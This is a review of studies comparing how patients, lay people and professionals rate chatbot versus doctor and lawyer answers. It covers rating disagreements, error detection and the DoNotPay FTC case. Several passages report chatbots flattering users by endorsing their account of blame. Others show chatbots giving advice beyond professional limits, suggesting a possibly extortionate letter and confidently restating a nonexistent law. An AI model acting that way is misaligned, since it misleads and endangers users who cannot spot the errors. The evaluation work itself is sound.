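| 4 years | 68 of 70 | 23 of 70 | 5 of 70 |
| 23 years | 70 of 70 | 39 of 70 | 12 of 70 |

The three reviewers agreed almost perfectly about which answer was better, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94. They agreed much less about which answers contained factual errors (0.49), and the most experienced reviewer found the most errors. Some of ChatGPT's errors were serious, such as describing Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. The errors reviewers picked out as most important in the centre's answers were omissions, such as not mentioning an increased risk of bleeding.

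If physicians with different amounts of experience can prefer the same answer but disagree about its errors, patients and physicians presumably can too, so a shared preference is weak evidence that two people noticed the same errors.

The three raters also agreed fairly well about the quality of the information (alpha = 0.79), partly because the two sources scored so differently. The median score was 5 for the centre's answers and 2 for ChatGPT's, so raters who noticed that difference would seem to agree even if they disagreed considerably about which of ChatGPT's answers were better.

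The blinding failed because the raters recognised ChatGPT's answers in at least 69 of 70 cases, so a dislike of AI may have added to the margin. They preferred the centre's answers even though these were shorter, with a median of 77 words compared with 186 for ChatGPT's. The study tested GPT-3.5 on difficult questions in German, so the error rate is weak evidence about current models.

### A split over accuracy

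In Yan and colleagues' study, patients thought ChatGPT's answers were slightly more accurate than the doctors', and specialists thought the opposite, but both groups found ChatGPT's more complete. The doctors' answers were a much stronger comparison than forum posts because specialists had prepared them for a published handbook, then in its ninth printing. Across all six raters, overall quality averaged 3.98 for ChatGPT and 3.95 for the doctors.

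One possible reason for the split is that patients used completeness as a clue to accuracy. Ratings of completeness and accuracy were closely correlated, at 0.76 for ChatGPT's answers and 0.79 for the doctors' answers. A patient who sees a full, well-organised answer may assume it is also correct, while a specialist can check the drug and the dose. However, Yan and colleagues calculated these correlations for all raters together, so we don't know whether patients relied on completeness more than specialists did.

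The study is less useful on empathy because its results are hard to reconcile. Yan and colleagues write that patients found the doctors more empathetic and that specialists saw no difference. Patients and specialists gave the same number of ratings, but the averages for the whole panel slightly favour ChatGPT, 4.06 to 3.99.

ChatGPT did worse on 20 questions that patients had helped to answer in the handbook (P = .006). These handbook answers mostly dealt with the psychological side of the illness. People who have lived with a disease for years may know what a newly diagnosed patient needs to hear, so answers written by a doctor alone aren't always the hardest for a chatbot to beat.

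### When patients are the harsher judges

Bai and colleagues' study of messages to oncologists is the best evidence that lay people don't automatically approve of whatever a chatbot writes. They collected 4,257 records of written consultations from 17 Chinese oncologists and had GPT-4 answer the patients' messages. They separated requests for explanations, such as what a scan result meant, from requests for help with treatment decisions. Three other oncologists and 20 cancer patients compared GPT-4's answers with the original oncologists' answers, with the two shown in random order.

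| Share of answers | Explanations: doctors | Explanations: chatbot | Decisions: doctors | Decisions: chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologists found an error | 4.9% | 7.6% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| Oncologists rated empathy "great" or "excellent" | 6.4% | 76.2% | 30.2% | 47.2% |
| Patients found the answer at least moderately trustworthy | 77.5% | 77.6% | 93.3% | 50.7% |
| Patients rated empathy "great" or "excellent" | 61.6% | 56.8% | 70.3% | 16.9% |

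Patients trusted the chatbot as much as the doctors when it explained something and far less when it helped with a decision. The oncologists, however, found more errors in its explanations than in its advice on decisions. The patients' distrust looks like good judgment in one respect, because a wrong decision about treatment can do more harm than a poor explanation.

Bai and colleagues conclude instead that the chatbot matched the doctors' accuracy in explanations and fell short only in decisions. Their counts don't support this. They report P values of 0.39 for the accuracy of explanations and below 0.001 for decisions, but repeating the chi-square test on their counts gives about 0.001 for explanations and 0.09 for decisions. The evidence that the chatbot was less accurate is therefore stronger for explanations than for decisions.

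Patients may have distrusted advice that oncologists considered 97 percent fully accurate because it didn't reflect their medical history. Patients who already know their oncologist often leave that history out of a message, and the chatbot had only the message. When a woman with a history of breast cancer complained of persistent back pain, the chatbot attributed it to her muscles and joints, but a doctor would have considered whether the cancer had spread. Patients can notice that an answer is generic without knowing any oncology. Missing information may explain their distrust better than Bai and colleagues' suggestion that long answers confused them, which doesn't easily account for their trust in the same chatbot's explanations.

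If that is what happened, the patients had a good reason to prefer the doctors, even when the chatbot's advice contained no error. They were judging whether the advice took account of the person asking, while the oncologists were judging whether it was medically sound. It's also possible that the patients were too suspicious. We can't tell from the study, because nobody recorded what happened to patients who followed either kind of advice. The panel was also small, and each member rated the answers to more than 400 records.

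Patients can also favour doctors when they compare a chatbot with their own experience of care. In *Evaluating interactions of patients with large language models for medical information*, 292 people seeking urological advice in 2024 put their questions to a GPT-4 chatbot. Most found it useful and easy to understand, but they rated urologists higher for answering questions clearly. They were comparing the chatbot with doctors they had met, who set a higher standard than a stranger's short post on a website.

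### What Ayers and colleagues measured

In a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, licensed healthcare professionals compared ChatGPT's answers to 195 Reddit questions with physicians' posts on the forum. They preferred ChatGPT's answers in 78.6 percent of their 585 evaluations, according to *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models*. People often cite the study as evidence that patients prefer ChatGPT to doctors, but no patients rated the answers.

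Lay people seem to share that opinion. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison with a large sample of online participants, who also rated the chatbot's answers higher for quality, empathy and trust. They gave higher empathy ratings to answers they believed a physician had written, regardless of who actually wrote them. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated answers to questions about weight-loss surgery. They scored the AI answers 1.1 points higher than the physicians' answers for completeness and 0.9 higher for empathy, but only 0.2 higher for clarity.

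### Does agreement depend on what people rate?

Few studies have asked both patients and physicians about the same quality of an answer. We might expect them to agree more about empathy and completeness than about medical accuracy, because a lay person can judge kindness more easily than accuracy.

| Quality | Study | Did the groups agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Bowel disease | Yes, both favoured the chatbot |
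| Completeness | Cancer, explanations | Partly: oncologists favoured the chatbot, patients saw no significant difference |
| Completeness | Cancer, decisions | No: oncologists saw no difference, patients favoured doctors |
| Empathy | Medical website | Yes, both favoured the chatbot |
| Empathy | Bowel disease | Unclear |
| Empathy | Cancer, both tasks | No: oncologists favoured the chatbot, patients favoured doctors |
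| Accuracy | Bowel disease | No: each group favoured a different source |

The expectation has some support for completeness and very little for empathy. Accuracy can't be compared fairly because only Yan and colleagues asked both groups about it. The oncologists and cancer patients both rated completeness, but the oncologists judged whether an answer left out anything clinically important, while the patients judged whether it dealt with everything they had asked.

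The evidence that chatbots have an advantage in empathy appears stronger in the wider literature. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies and combined the empathy ratings from four. Chatbots scored about one standard deviation higher than physicians, with a plausible range from 0.44 to 1.60. Richter and colleagues note that both patients and professionals favoured AI.

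The review's ten studies don't include the cancer messages, where patients disagreed most strongly with that verdict. The results of the four combined studies also differed considerably. The review reports Yan and colleagues' scores for overall quality as scores for empathy, but this probably matters little because both pairs of scores are nearly equal.

Professionals don't always find AI answers more empathetic either. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 healthcare professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care. Their ratings of AI and physician explanations did not differ significantly, and they preferred AI drafts that a physician had revised.

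### The size of the difference

The size of the quality difference explains the results better. Suppose patients lean 0.3 points towards the chatbot because they like its style, while physicians lean 0.3 points towards the doctors because they notice finer errors.

| Chatbot's advantage before either leaning | Patients' rating gap | Physicians' rating gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1.3 | +0.7 | Both prefer the chatbot |
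| 0.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 | They disagree |

Raters' leanings are the same in both rows, but they change which answer wins only when the ratings are close. This fits the results for the medical website, where the chatbot led by about a point on most measures, and the bowel disease handbook, where the overall scores were almost equal.

This explanation is limited because researchers measure the difference between answers with the raters' own scores, so disagreement between the groups can make the average difference look small. Patients can also see a large difference where physicians see a small one, as they did with advice on cancer treatment. A wide margin in user ratings alone therefore does not guarantee that physicians would choose the same answer.

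For forum questions, the gap between ratings of chatbot and physician answers remains wide with newer models. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Reddit replies from users tagged as physicians. In nine of ten areas, at least 45 percent of the ratings of the physicians' replies were negative. More than 90 percent of the ratings of Gemini's replies were positive in nine of ten areas. Patients and physicians would probably agree about which answers were better overall, but they could still disagree about whether a particular answer was safe to follow or better than advice from a doctor who knew the patient.

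## Do people prefer chatbot legal advice, and what do lawyers find in it?

Members of the British public were slightly more willing to act on ChatGPT's legal advice than on lawyers' when they didn't know which was which. Lawyers who graded chatbots' answers to everyday legal questions found many errors and omissions, but AI products have outscored lawyers on the kind of research questions law firms handle. These findings are hard to combine because nobody seems to have asked lay people and lawyers to rate the same legal answers.

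### Willingness to act on the advice

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) ran three online experiments with 288 UK residents for *Objection Overruled!*. They prepared 18 short legal problems modelled on questions from a British legal advice forum on Reddit, six each on traffic, planning and property law. GPT-4o, which is now old, answered all of them. So did three lawyers with expertise in those areas, who hadn't seen the chatbot's answers. One of the lawyers co-wrote the paper.

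In the first experiment, 100 people each read nine answers from the chatbot and nine from lawyers. For each answer, they rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Everyone knew that some answers came from lawyers and some from a language model, but only half saw each answer labelled with its source. The second experiment repeated the unlabelled version with 78 new people.

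| Experiment | Participants | Chatbot | Lawyers | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 | <0.001 |
| First, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.28 |
| Second, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.002 |

On average, participants in both experiments mildly preferred the chatbot's advice. They were fairly confident about acting on either kind of advice, and the gap was half a point in the first experiment and a quarter of a point in the second. If the differences between people follow a bell curve, the reported effect sizes imply that roughly 71 percent of participants in the first experiment and 64 percent in the second rated the chatbot's answers higher on average.

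Labelling answers with their source seemed to help the lawyers. Their answers scored 0.56 points higher in the labelled group than in the unlabelled group, while the chatbot's scored 0.19 higher. Similarly, in the medical experiment by Shekar and colleagues, labelling accurate answers as a doctor's raised trust in them. But the evidence that the label changed people's preference is weak. The P value was 0.04 and the Bayes factor was 1.58, so the data were only about one and a half times as likely if the label mattered as if it didn't.

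In the third experiment, 110 other people guessed the source of each answer on a scale from "definitely" the language model to "definitely" a lawyer. Their score for telling the two apart was 0.59, which means that a typical participant given one answer of each kind would pick out the lawyer's 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. Other people reading the same answers still preferred the language model's.

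Three of the chatbot's 18 answers opened with a phrase such as "As a lawyer", which may have inflated the preference for the chatbot. The researchers removed these phrases only for the third experiment. But these three answers can't account for the whole gap in the first experiment. They were a sixth of the chatbot's answers, so to produce the gap alone they would have had to score almost three points above the lawyers' average of 6.74, which is more than the scale allows.

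A larger uncertainty is whether the result would hold for other lawyers, since each area of law had only one. The P values indicate how reliably people preferred these particular answers, but not how they would respond to different lawyers or questions.

Schneiders and colleagues did not assess whether any of the advice was correct, so their experiments show that people preferred the chatbot's advice but not whether they trusted advice that was wrong. People were right to prefer GPT-4o's answers if those answers were better than the lawyers'.

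The chatbot's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170, so length doesn't explain the preference as it might for some medical answers. The chatbot's language was harder to read, scoring 72 on a readability scale where 60 counts as very difficult, compared with 57 for the lawyers. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality.

Another possible reason is that lawyers hedge. One tenant asked about a landlord who had allowed a dog and later pointed to a "no pets" clause. The lawyer explained that a spoken promise might have changed the lease, called this a hard argument to make, and discussed a Supreme Court ruling on the point. The chatbot said the promise might count if the tenant had evidence of it, and suggested contacting a housing charity if negotiations failed. The chatbot's answer contained less legal argument, but its clear next step may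 have raised its score because the researchers asked how confident people would feel acting on the advice.

### The garden fence

The paper prints one pair of answers that give quite different advice. A homeowner is building a metal fence, and a neighbour objects to its colour. The council has refused planning permission and told the homeowner to put up a plain timber fence instead.

GPT-4o advised the homeowner to comply. It said the refusal showed a failure to follow local regulations, cited parts of two 1990 planning statutes, warned of fines and enforcement, and recommended a specialist lawyer.

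The lawyer said that a fence doesn't need planning permission if it meets the conditions in a 2015 order on permitted development, and that those conditions limit a fence's height but not its material or colour. Stricter rules may apply in a national park or conservation area or around a listed building. A homeowner who ignored them could have to take the fence down and might be committing an offence.

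Nobody checked either answer for the study, and the case against the chatbot rests on the lawyer's reading of the order. If that reading is right, an ordinary homeowner who followed the chatbot's advice would give up the fence for no legal reason. If the house is in a conservation area, complying may be sensible, and the two answers lead to much the same result. The chatbot mentioned conservation areas but did not say that the answer might depend on whether the house was in one.

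The lawyer's answer is also incomplete because it doesn't explain how to challenge the council's existing refusal of permission or what to say to the council.

A lay reader would have trouble choosing between the answers because both sound official and cite legislation. The chatbot's advice also feels safer to follow, since obeying the council rarely gets people into trouble. Readers might say they are confident acting on it more because it seems safe than because they believe it states the law correctly.

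The difference was easier to see in a traffic question from a man who wrote that his father had broken "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". No law of that name exists, but GPT-4o repeated the name and explained what the section prohibits. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and explained the offence under that Act.

### Trust after using a chatbot

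Two student projects, both weaker evidence than a peer-reviewed study, looked at how people respond when they use a chatbot themselves. *Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, surveyed more than 900 people, and 21 percent said they had used a chatbot for legal advice. The vast majority of those users had found the advice credible and acted on it. Participants then discussed a legal scenario with a chatbot in an experiment. Beforehand, they saw a warning, a marketing claim about GPT-4's bar exam performance, or neither. The warnings varied in strength. Neither the warnings nor the claim had a significant effect on trust, though stronger warnings may have had a small one.

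Students in a law and design class at Stanford (2024) interviewed 43 people, about half of them in the lobby of a California courthouse. Each person imagined coming home to an eviction notice and asked ChatGPT, Bing or Bard what to do. Their average trust in the tool rose from 2.3 to 3.4 out of 6 after an average of 1.6 prompts. The students noticed that the chatbots often gave incomplete lists of rights or resources without saying so, and that inexperienced users could assume such a list covered everything they needed.

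These results make overtrust plausible but don't establish it, because the rise in trust may have been reasonable for people who had never used a chatbot and found it better than they expected.

### Lawyers' grades for everyday questions

For *ChatGPT, I Have a Legal Question?*, Ryan and Hardie, two lawyers who supervise a free advice clinic at the Open University in Britain, tested chatbots on six common problems from the clinic. They phrased each problem as someone with no legal knowledge would. They put the questions to ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Bing and Bard in May and October 2023, and all of these versions are now old.

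Of the 24 first answers, three were correct under UK law, ten were too general to be useful, six were legally wrong, and five described the law of another country, usually the United States. Where necessary, the lawyers then asked the chatbots whether any English law covered the problem. They scored each chatbot's advice from 0 to 5 for accuracy, and the totals below add up the four chatbots' scores.

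| Problem | Accuracy (out of 20) | A fault the lawyers found |
|---|---|---|
| Refund for a necklace bought online | 17 | Bing didn't name the relevant laws |
| Broken washing machine | 14 | Bard suggested complaining to an agency that doesn't exist in the UK |
| Neighbour's loud party | 13 | No chatbot stressed that the noise must be repeated |
| Dismissal for being pregnant | 9 | Three chatbots left out the three-month deadline for a claim |
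| Unpaid child maintenance | 8 | All four wrongly pointed to the courts |
| Divorce after an affair | 7 | Bing and Bard cited outdated law |

The chatbots did best on shopping and worst on family matters and employment, where a mistake can do far more harm. Leaving out the deadline is especially serious, because a woman who followed the rest of the advice but waited four months could lose her right to bring a claim.

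ChatGPT-4, the only paid model, earned 73 percent of the available points for accuracy, compared with 47 to 57 percent for the free ones. But these scores overstate how accurate the answers would be for someone who doesn't know what to ask next. ChatGPT-4 got full marks on the pregnancy question even though it first answered with American law and corrected itself only after the follow-up question.

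The test was small, and the two graders knew they were reading chatbot answers. They had no lawyers' answers for comparison, so we can't tell how well a lawyer would have done given the same one or two sentences and no chance to ask where the client lived.

Later tests show that the choice of model still matters. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), a professional lawyer graded four models on 50 legal questions. Average scores ranged from 4.25 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to 3.38 for Meta's Llama 3. An AI judge had ranked a different model first. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), an AI judge also disagreed sharply with a Polish examining committee on legal substance.

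### When AI scores higher than lawyers

The best evidence in favour of AI comes from *VLAIR* (2025), a report on legal research by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products. Law firms supplied 200 questions about American law, with reference answers. In July 2025, ChatGPT and three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) answered the questions. Lawyers from an American firm answered the same questions within two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI.

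Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers blind, with at least two graders for each. Accuracy made up 50 percent of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40 percent, and clarity and presentation 10 percent. The AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialist products, at 80 percent, but cited weaker sources.

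This is a much fairer comparison than one with a forum post or an unpaid one-paragraph summary. It measures thoroughness as well as correctness. A fully accurate and clear answer with no useful citations would score only 60 percent. The lawyers tended to answer briefly and lost points whenever the reference answer contained more detail, but they received fewer zeros than the AI products.

| Question | Lawyers | AI products |
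|---|---|---|
| Can a buyer cancel a sale or claim triple damages in California if a sponsor used an unlicensed broker? | 100% | 3% to 80% |
| Does the Federal Trade Commission regulate nonprofits or trade associations? | 18% | 80% to 100% |
| What are the new thresholds in a particular commodity trading rule? | 98% to 100% | 98% to 100% |

The broker question is the most relevant to lay users. "Sponsor" and "broker" referred to the sale of securities, which the lawyers understood from context, but some of the AI products treated it as a real estate question and so searched for the wrong law. On the trade associations question, the lawyers gave the general rule but didn't properly explain the exceptions.

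Vals AI also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75 percent of questions by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by an average of only 9 points when they came out ahead. These margins don't fit the overall scores:

0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9 = 21 points

The overall scores differ by just 5 to 9 points. Vals AI must have calculated the margins in some other way, and the overall scores are safer to rely on.

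The published results also probably favor stronger products, because vendors chose whether to take part and could withdraw before publication. At least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). One or more of the participants are also customers of Vals AI. Vals AI's first report, in February 2025, compared AI with lawyers on seven other tasks, but it is weaker evidence of what lawyers think because the answers were scored automatically, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*.

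Hemrajani's smaller study, *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), had similar results. It asked 50 advanced law students to rate work by five models and a lawyer with one year of experience. The case involved a woman who found an insect in her drink at a hotel. The students didn't know that a person had written any of the work, and they rated the lawyer's one-page summary of the dispute slightly below every model's. When asked to guess who had written the legal advice, 55 percent thought a human had written GPT-4's and 48 percent thought a human had written the lawyer's. The models did worse at specialised legal research, where they often invented material. Law students have more legal training than lay people but less than practising lawyers, and one junior lawyer's work can't represent the whole profession's.

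AI's success on professional research questions is compatible with its poor results at the advice clinic because the tests differed. The models in the Vals AI test were two years newer, and a law firm had already decided what the legal question was and which jurisdiction to search, which a person with a legal problem usually hasn't done.

### Questions a lawyer would have asked

Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, tested newer models on problems closer to those of real clients. They started from 65 American court cases about people who had practised law without a licence, in fields such as immigration, foreclosure and family law. From each case they wrote a first-person account of the client's situation and three requests for the kind of help the court had reserved for lawyers. They gave these to 23 models released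 between 2023 and 2026.

Using an AI classifier, they found that 58.4 percent of the responses gave legal advice of that kind, and that newer models gave it more often. This measures whether a chatbot does a lawyer's work, without assessing the quality of that work. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, gave such advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025. Between the two releases, Anthropic, which makes both models, dropped an instruction to avoid giving the impression of specific legal advice.

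Newer models also seemed less likely to recommend a lawyer, but that trend could be due to chance (P = 0.077). The drop within a conversation was clearer, with the typical model recommending a lawyer or legal aid 12.6 percentage points less often in its second reply than in its first. Tests that use single questions may therefore make chatbots look more cautious than they are.

Four attorneys then reviewed ten conversations each in their own fields. They described much of the advice as incomplete or misleading and some of it as dangerous. In an injury case, one chatbot suggested a letter threatening a complaint to the state insurance department, which a reviewer said might count as extortion. In immigration cases, some chatbots listed forms that would have made an incomplete application, which the authorities might have rejected.

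The lawyers' main complaint was that chatbots didn't ask for the facts they needed. For example, chatbots failed to ask about neurological injuries after a car accident. One attorney explained that clients tend to focus on broken bones or whatever seems most serious to them, so a lawyer has to ask about the rest.

The chatbots also tended to answer the question the user had asked even when a lawyer would have started with a different one. When a homeowner asked how to stop a forced sale of the house, several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, suggested steps such as filing for bankruptcy, which may well stop the sale. But an attorney said the first task was to understand the owner's finances, because there might be an alternative to foreclosure, or a delay might let the owner sell the house for a better price. The homeowner might reasonably have been satisfied with the chatbots'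 direct answer.

The cancer patients in Bai and colleagues' study may have distrusted treatment advice because it didn't reflect their history. Someone facing a first foreclosure may not know which facts matter, so they could find it harder to notice when legal advice doesn't reflect their circumstances.

We can't tell from this review how often chatbots give dangerous advice, because Escher and colleagues sorted the attorneys' comments into themes but didn't report how many conversations had a serious fault. Some of the worst examples came from a small DeepSeek model that is now old. The attorneys also knew they were reading chatbot answers, which may have affected their judgment. *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024) tested for this effect with 75 lawyers and law students. The review also didn't include lawyers' answers to the same requests for comparison. The attorneys did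 praise some things, such as encouraging people to get help and listing places to find it.

### No shared set of answers

In Yan and colleagues' study of bowel disease, patients and specialists scored the same answers for accuracy. No comparable study of legal answers appears to exist, although a law journal may have published one. The closest legal studies each used only one kind of rater.

| Study | Raters | Whose answers | Did they rate accuracy? |
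|---|---|---|---|
| Schneiders and colleagues | 178 lay people | GPT-4o and three lawyers | No |
| Ryan and Hardie | 2 lawyers | Four chatbots | Yes |
| Vals AI | Lawyers and law librarians | Four AI products and lawyers | Yes |
| Hemrajani | 50 law students | Five models and one lawyer | Yes |
| Escher and colleagues | 4 lawyers | Chatbots only | Yes, in written comments |

*Intelligent Legal Assistant* (2025) asked 100 users to score four AI systems for accuracy and satisfaction. The paper's own system scored highest on both. The paper doesn't state whether the users had legal training, and there are no scores from lawyers to check the users' accuracy ratings against.

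The lay preference and the error rate come from studies with different questions, models and countries, so together they don't show that people prefer wrong legal advice. We don't know whether the participants who preferred GPT-4o's answers were choosing the worse advice, the better advice or a mixture of the two.

The missing study would be fairly easy to run. Schneiders and colleagues have published all 36 of their answers along with the participants' ratings, so a few specialist lawyers could grade the answers blind. Comparing the lawyers' grades with the participants' ratings would show whether people were more willing to act on the correct answers, and whether they noticed the mistakes in the others.

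### How people use chatbots for legal problems

JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* has the best recent figures on how many people in Britain use chatbots for legal help. JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (about one in six) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26 percent among people aged 18 to 24 and 10 percent among those aged 55 to 64.

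Only 6 percent of chatbot users, which would be about 14 people, relied on a chatbot alone. Chatbot users consulted an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for other people with disputes. They were less likely to have asked a solicitor (33.9 percent against 44.6 percent) but somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice or a legal helpline. These comparisons don't show that chatbots replace solicitors, because chatbot users are younger and may have different problems.

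Using several sources could protect people from a chatbot's mistakes if at least one other source is reliable and they notice that it contradicts the chatbot. The survey didn't examine whether this happens.

Seventy-seven people shared their chatbot conversations. They asked about their rights, had letters drafted and wanted legal language put in plain words. Some asked for reassurance, and others used the chatbot to check on their own lawyers. One was unhappy to learn that a solicitor handling a property purchase had verified a building's height on Google Maps. Legal advice is a credence good, meaning that clients find it hard to judge its quality even after they receive it. It makes sense for them to look for a second opinion, but a client who can't judge the solicitor's work will also struggle to judge the chatbot's view of it.

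JUSTICE did not assess the quality of the replies, and we do not know how the disputes turned out. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) collected Reddit users' accounts of using AI for legal problems. Among posts that described invented or incorrect legal information, 15 percent reported a favourable outcome and 10 percent an adverse one. One user nearly failed to notify the person he was suing because the chatbot had made up a court address. Nobody verified these accounts, and people can report only the errors they discovered. Someone who accepted a low settlement because a chatbot undervalued the claim might call the result a success.

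### A "robot lawyer" without lawyers' tests

DoNotPay, an American subscription service, sold legal help without checking whether it was any good. It began in 2015 as a chatbot for fighting traffic tickets and later offered help with many other legal matters. The company called it "the world's first robot lawyer". It advertised that customers could sue for assault without a lawyer and produce "perfectly valid legal documents", according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

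In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged DoNotPay with deceiving its customers. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its documents and advice were as good as a human lawyer's, and had not hired attorneys to check the quality and accuracy of its legal features. The company settled, so no court ruled on how good the advice was.

Good customer reviews would not have answered the FTC's objection, because few customers could tell whether a tidy demand letter cited the right law or gave up a stronger claim.

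The final order, from January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000. In the settlement, the company also agreed to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features, and to stop claiming without evidence that its service could replace a professional, according to the FTC's case summary.

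## Which errors do lay raters miss, and why?

Lay raters miss some errors because they lack the professional knowledge to recognize them, and others because they don't check statements they could look up. Confident wording makes factual errors harder to notice. Longer explanations raise trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

### What it takes to see an error

Anyone who reads carefully can notice when an answer contradicts itself, strays from the question or is too unclear to follow. Factual errors take more effort to catch, but a lay person can often check the claims. For example, ChatGPT claimed that Actrapid is a painkiller, but a quick search would show that it is a brand of insulin.

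Other errors are hard to see without training because every statement in the answer may be true somewhere, or for someone.

| Error | Medical example | Legal example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A reply about a sore calf after a long flight doesn't mention a blood clot | A reply about dismissal for being pregnant leaves out the three-month deadline for a claim |
| Misjudged urgency | A reply puts a headache with disturbed vision down to eye strain | A reply tells a tenant to spend a month gathering evidence when her response to court papers is due within days |
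| Right answer to the wrong case | A reply blames muscles and joints for persistent back pain in a woman who has had breast cancer | A reply to a British user applies American law |

The tenant's case and the sore calf are both invented examples. Readers can't notice an omission unless they know what a complete answer would contain, since an omission leaves no suspicious phrase to look up. To judge urgency, they have to know which unlikely causes are dangerous. Law from the wrong country is sometimes easier to spot. A British reader may wonder why an answer mentions an American agency, but a general statement of American law can look ordinary.

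### Facts that people could have checked

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether lay raters find errors when asked to look for them. The raters read news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by five language models that are now old. The researchers told the raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They had asked the models to write in different styles, and checked about 300 of the texts themselves. The table gives the share of texts in which each group found a fault.

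| Requested style | False facts: lay raters | False facts: researchers | Irrelevant material: lay raters | Irrelevant material: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% | 6.3% | 10.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Technical | 4.4% | 18.6% | 5.0% | 3.4% |

Lay and expert raters were fairly close on irrelevant material, which a reader can see, but far apart on false facts. Even if all their flags were correct, lay raters caught only about one in five of the default-style texts that contained false facts.

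Lack of knowledge can't fully explain why lay raters miss errors. The raters also checked whether texts misrepresented their source material, which was on the screen. They flagged 5.0 percent of the default texts for this, while the researchers flagged 15.2 percent. Judging by the pay, a typical rater spent less than three minutes on a pair of texts while looking for seven kinds of error. Someone clicking a star rating would probably spend less time.

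The researchers' own figures are uncertain, because they checked only about 60 texts in each style and knew what they were testing. They also found that lay raters let a general impression affect their judgment of facts. When the researchers paired a question with an answer meant for a different question, raters rated the answer less factual, although its facts hadn't changed.

### Wrong medical advice on purpose

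People did better with medical answers in Denecke and Gabarron (2026), *But it sounded confident*. The study had 115 people, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, rate 15 chatbot answers about five complaints. An AI service had written ten answers meant to be accurate and five meant to be inaccurate. These are the ratings of the inaccurate ones:

| Complaint | Called it inaccurate | Neutral | Called it accurate |
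|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 41.7% | 31.3% | 27.0% |
| Rash | 58.3% | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 41.7% | 22.6% | 35.7% |
| Heartburn | 76.5% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| Child with high fever | 71.3% | 11.3% | 17.4% |

On average, participants recognized the inaccurate answers as inaccurate 58 percent of the time and wrongly judged the accurate answers to be inaccurate 14 percent of the time. In the MIT experiment, lay people rejected only 13 percent of the low-accuracy answers.

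The difference may be due more to the answers than to the people rating them. Some errors were blunt. The heartburn answer told the user to ignore the symptom because heartburn is "never dangerous", and most participants recognized the error. The headache answer sounded sensible. It suggested eye strain or dehydration and recommended rest and water, and more than a third of participants accepted it. The order of the answers also made the task easier. The inaccurate answer was the second of three for every complaint, so participants had normally just read an accurate answer about the same symptom, a comparison that a patient who asks one question doesn't have.

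Denecke and Gabarron found that false reassurance was easiest to spot in answers about heartburn and among the hardest to spot in answers about chest pain. Yet they suggest that people can spot it more easily for well-known dangers such as chest pain than for heartburn or a rash. They decided which answers were accurate without asking a clinician, so the detection rates depend on their own medical judgment.

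### Agreement that passes for support

The most direct recent comparison of lay and trained raters is about emotional support, so it can't show whether lay people would notice a wrong dose or a missed diagnosis. In that study, Chi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 reply to people in distress and examined how far lay raters noticed when a reply agreed with the user's account of causes and blame (labeled "Endorse"). Lay raters and two clinically trained raters used versions of the same checklist, which also covered soothing the user and reframing the situation.

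The detection rates below are for behaviours that both trained raters marked as present. Each reply had about three lay raters, and a behaviour counts as noticed if most of them ticked it.

| Measure | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Specificity | 59% | 80% | 86% |
| Agreement among single lay raters (intraclass correlation) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
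| Agreement of lay average with trained average (weighted kappa) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Agreement between the two trained raters (weighted kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

The detection rates are shares of instances, not of replies, since one reply could contain up to three instances of each behaviour.

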